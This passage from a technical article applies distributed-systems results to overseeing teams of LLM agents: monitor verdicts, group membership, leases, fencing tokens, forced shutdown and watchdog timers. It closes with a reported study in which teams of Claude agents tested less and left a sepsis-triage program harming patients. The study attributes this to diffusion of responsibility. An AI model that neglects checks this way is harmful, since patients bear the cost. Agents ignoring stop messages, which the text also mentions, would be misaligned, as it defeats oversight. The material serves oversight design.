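| A's monitor reads before the other writes | orange, green | orange, red |
| Each sees the other's report | green, green | red, red |
| The other monitor reads before A's writes | green, green | red, green |

The number of verdicts a property needs depends on how often the right answer can change as more reports arrive. With A's report alone, the state is incorrect. B's report makes it correct, and C's makes it incorrect again. The *alternation number* is the length of the longest such sequence, which is 3 for this property. Fraigniaud and colleagues state two theorems about it:

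- For every $n \geq 1$ and every $k$ with $1 \leq k < n$, there is a property of $n$ processes with alternation number $k$ that requires at least $k$ verdicts. For $k = n$, there is one that requires at least $n+1$.
- There is a monitoring method that, for every $k \geq 1$, handles every property with alternation number $k$ using at most $k+1$ verdicts.

The alternation number can't exceed $n$, so $n+1$ verdicts are always enough.

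### Verdicts on a growing log

*Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification* (Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues) extends this work from single states to sequences of states. It expresses properties in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "every request eventually gets an answer". A monitor checking such properties, even one working alone, can use four verdicts: permanently satisfied, permanently violated, presumably satisfied and presumably violated. If D has asked for a review and nobody has answered yet, the right verdict is "presumably violated" rather than "permanently violated", because an answer may still come.

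Two monitors sometimes need more than these four verdicts. One example is the rule that each of two review requests, if made, must be answered, and that no answer may come before its request.

| | Only request 1 exists, and B has answered it | B has answered request 1, but nobody has answered request 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | Presumably satisfied | Presumably violated |
| First monitor | Has seen request 1 but not the answer: "presumably violated" | Has seen everything: "presumably violated" |
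| Second monitor | Has seen everything: "presumably satisfied" | Has seen only request 1 and its answer: "presumably satisfied" |

The monitors give the same verdicts in both cases, so even knowing which monitor gave which verdict doesn't help. Neither monitor has crashed, and at least one of them has observed every relevant fact.

Bonakdarpour and colleagues solve this by adding levels of certainty, and the verdict with the higher level prevails. In the simplest version, a monitor's level is the number of times the answer could have changed as the monitor gathered its current facts. In the first case, the first monitor is at level 1 and the second at level 2, so "presumably satisfied" prevails. In the second case, the first monitor is at level 3 and the second at level 2, so "presumably violated" prevails.

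Their alternation number counts how many times the answer changes. They prove that for every $k \geq 0$, there is a formula with alternation number $2k$ that more than $2k$ monitors need at least $2k+1$ verdicts to monitor correctly. They also prove that for every $\ell \geq 0$, monitors can handle every formula with alternation number $\ell$ using $2\lceil \ell/2 \rceil + 4$ verdicts. The rule about two review requests has alternation number 4, so eight verdicts are enough.

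These results assume that the monitors finish observing, communicating and giving verdicts before the system changes again. The verdicts need to be correct only if no monitor crashes during that time. A repository that four agents are editing changes often, but the monitors can all judge the same fixed commit. Bonakdarpour and colleagues leave the case of lying monitors to future work.

The lower bounds limit monitors that must choose from a short list of verdicts. Monitors of LLM agents can attach the messages and files they have seen to their reports, and whoever collects the reports can combine this evidence and apply the rule directly. A majority vote among monitors would be worse, because one monitor that has seen everything should outweigh several that have seen less.

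### Removing an agent by common decision

If the monitors suspect D, the team may want to exclude it. The remaining agents need the same list of members, or A may count a vote from D that B ignores. Keeping these lists consistent as agents leave and join is the *group membership* problem. *On the Impossibility of Group Membership* (1996) proves that no algorithm solves the version in which the whole group follows a single sequence of lists in an asynchronous system with crashes. This holds even if the group is allowed to remove or kill healthy members it wrongly suspects.

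Permission to kill suspected agents doesn't solve the problem because the group must still agree on which to remove. A may suspect D while D suspects A, and choosing between them is much like choosing between two versions of the database layer.

The workarounds for FLP also help here. Schiper and Toueg, in *From Set Membership to Group Membership*, treat the membership list as an ordinary set whose elements happen to be processes, and the processes agree on its contents. A team could therefore use Paxos to decide on "remove D", like any other proposal, and number each new list. If long delays persist, the removal may never go through, but no two agents will hold different lists with the same number. Franceschetti and Bruck, in *A group membership algorithm with a practical specification*, weaken the requirements instead. Their processes must keep a consistent history of lists, which lets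 them put failures and recoveries in order.

Removing D from the list only changes how the other agents treat D. It may be healthy, unaware of its removal and still able to deploy code.

### Protocols that stay safe when the detector is wrong

*Indulgent Algorithms* (Guerraoui, 2000) calls an algorithm *indulgent* if it tolerates unreliable failure detection. According to *A General Characterization of Indulgence* (Guerraoui and Lynch), no process in such an algorithm can take an irrevocable action based on whether another process has failed. Under that paper's definition, nothing the processes observe can rule out a future that the algorithm is supposed to tolerate. If the algorithm must tolerate one crash among four agents and none has crashed so far, agent D might crash now or keep running, however long it has been silent.

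Guerraoui and Raynal's *The Information Structure of Indulgent Consensus* calls an algorithm indulgent if it never violates the safety of consensus, however the failure detector behaves. Paxos is indulgent, because false suspicions of the leader can delay a decision but can't cause conflicting decisions. Chandra and Toueg's protocol for Strong detectors isn't indulgent, because each agent may decide alone if the detector wrongly suspects everyone.

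Some problems have no indulgent solution. Suppose A, B, C and D want to merge their changes together. They must merge if all four vote yes and nobody crashes, and they may cancel only if someone votes no or crashes. If D is silent, the others can't merge, because D may vote no. They can't cancel either, because D may be healthy and about to vote yes. This problem is called non-blocking atomic commit, and Guerraoui and Lynch prove that no indulgent algorithm can solve it, even if at most one process can fail, and only before the algorithm starts.

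The team can avoid the problem by allowing itself to cancel a merge on suspicion alone. If the suspicion is false, the team has to repeat the merge, but the merge is never left partially done.

M can choose its responses in the same way. After ten minutes of silence, it can stop giving D new tasks, ask C to start on the payment code as well, or alert a person. If D returns, the team has wasted some effort but lost no work. MeshHeal's isolation is also reversible, because an isolated agent can return after a successful probe. Deleting D's unmerged work isn't reversible, so M shouldn't do it on suspicion alone.

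### Permits that a returning agent can't reuse

When M gives D's job to C, C and D may both try to do it. For deployments, M can prevent this with a *lease*, a permission that expires at a set time. If D's lease runs until 12:10, M can wait slightly longer, to allow for differences between M's and D's clocks, and then give C a new lease without knowing whether D has crashed. If D is healthy, it only has to ask for a new lease.

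The deployment server must check D's lease even if D has already checked it. D's host might check the lease at 12:09:59 and then freeze because someone closes the laptop. When the laptop wakes at 12:30, the host continues with the next instruction and sends the deployment command after the lease has expired.

Numbered permits, which engineers often call fencing tokens, provide this protection without clocks. Each new permit has a higher number than the last, and the server rejects any command whose number is lower than the highest it has received. Suppose D holds permit 7 when M suspects it has crashed and issues permit 8 to C. Once the server has received number 8, it rejects D's commands, however late they arrive, without having to determine whether D crashed. Until then, D can still deploy with permit 7, so M should register permit 8 with the server before giving it to C.

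An ordinary email service doesn't check permit numbers, so the team would have to send its requests through a gateway that checks them. The check matters most just before an irreversible step. If D's permit is outdated, D can still draft a customer email or prepare a release on a test server, since the worst outcome is wasted work. Sending the email or switching customers to the new release should require the current permit.

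### Leases in a smart home

*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these ideas to a home with about ten devices and four LLM agents. The root agent takes the user's requests and is the only one that can authorise changes. One manager agent controls devices such as lights and speakers, and another operates apps on a phone. A librarian agent records events in a git repository but can't control any device.

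To dim the lights, a manager proposes a command. The root checks it against the repository's current state and a policy file, then issues a lease. The lease specifies the manager, the device, the permitted operation and range of values, the repository version used for the decision, and an expiry time. The ordinary program that controls the lights is designed to reject a command if its lease is missing, expired, out of scope or tied to an outdated version.

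The repository version works roughly like a permit number. However, git identifies versions by hashes, which have no numerical order, so whatever checks a lease must compare it with the current version. If the checker receives the latest version late, it could still accept an old lease.

If a manager's heartbeat is missing for two consecutive intervals (60 seconds by default), the root marks it as unresponsive. The root then checks the repository to see which of the manager's tasks were finished. It reassigns an unfinished task only if another live manager has the right capability and the root can issue a new lease. Otherwise, it retries later or asks a person.

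In a live demonstration, Zhan and colleagues restarted a manager, which tried to repeat an old command with its old lease. The root rejected the command, and the manager had to load the current state and request a new lease. The system rejected stale commands in all five trials and expired or invalid leases in all five others, with no false rejections. Checking a lease nearly always took less than 0.01 milliseconds, while each model call typically took one to five seconds.

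Five trials are few, but ordinary code should give the same result every time it makes this comparison. A bigger limitation is that the root did the rejecting, so the demonstration doesn't show whether the device programs would stop a command that bypassed the root. Zhan and colleagues also assume that agents are honest and can fail only by crashing. If the root crashed, nobody could issue new leases, so the managers could make no changes once their existing leases expired.

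### Shutting down the suspect

M can also make its suspicion true by having D's host killed. If M waits for confirmation that D has stopped before reporting a crash, the other agents never receive a false report. They can then release D's locks, or cancel a joint merge even under the strict rule. M's list of crashed agents is as accurate as a Perfect detector's, but it may be incomplete, because if the network to D's machine fails, the confirmation may never arrive and M has to keep waiting.

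A false suspicion now destroys D's context and any unsaved work. With the 120-second timeout in the earlier example, M would kill a healthy D about every 15 minutes. Storing state outside the agents reduces how much is lost each time. In HearthNet, every incoming message triggers a new model call based on the repository, so a restarted agent can continue from the recorded state.

Wrongful shutdowns can also leave the team with too few agents for a quorum. If there are several monitors, agent A's monitor might shut down agent B while B's monitor shuts down A. The monitors should therefore leave shutdowns to a single authority or first agree on them by consensus, though reaching consensus may delay the shutdown.

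A message asking D to stop isn't enough. D may not read it until its current turn ends, the model may ignore it, or a faulty host may not enforce it. Something outside the agent must enforce the stop, such as the operating system, the cloud provider's controls or the server that issues credentials. Killing the host doesn't stop commands it has already sent or jobs it has started on other machines, so M should also revoke D's permits.

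With a *watchdog timer*, M doesn't need confirmation that D has stopped. D's machine switches itself off unless M renews D's permission to run every few minutes. If M loses contact, it stops renewing and waits until the timer must have run out. This works only if the timer measures time accurately enough. For example, a timer that pauses while a laptop sleeps would let D resume when the laptop wakes.

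### Who checks for problems?

None of these measures helps if nobody notices a problem, and agents in a team may check less than a single agent would. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders, using five Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but meeting both targets is impossible on the test data.

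The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams of Mythos Preview agents than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts. Teams of Mythos Preview agents were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data or to discover that it harmed patients. When they did discover the harm, they were also less likely to try to fix it. The coders tended to stay within their assigned modules. Srinivasan and colleagues call this *diffusion of responsibility*.

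They then tested changes to the team. The table shows each change's estimated gain over the ordinary team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught. The last column shows the gain that remains after statistically adjusting for whether anyone tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

| Change | Gain | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
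| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |
| Group chat (gain not statistically significant) | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 3.9 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any file. Most of the lead's effect disappears after the adjustment, which suggests that the lead helped mainly by getting the team to check and fix more. The specification seems to have made the coders more cautious without making them check more. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to focus on safety.

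Adding a safety lead helped Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1 unevenly, and combining it with a specification worked more reliably. In a second task, building a news recommender, a safety lead alone helped inconsistently, and differences in checking explained less of the gap. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, so a team's result on one task may not predict its result on another. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome. It had to quote evidence, but seeing the outcome may still have made the link between checking and safety look stronger than it was.

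A single safety lead can also crash or fall silent. M can number each appointment to the role and have the release server accept only test results signed by the current lead for the exact version being released. If the lead goes silent, M appoints another with a higher number, and the release waits until the new lead has run the tests. If the old lead was only slow, the server rejects its late approval, and the team loses only the time needed to repeat the tests.
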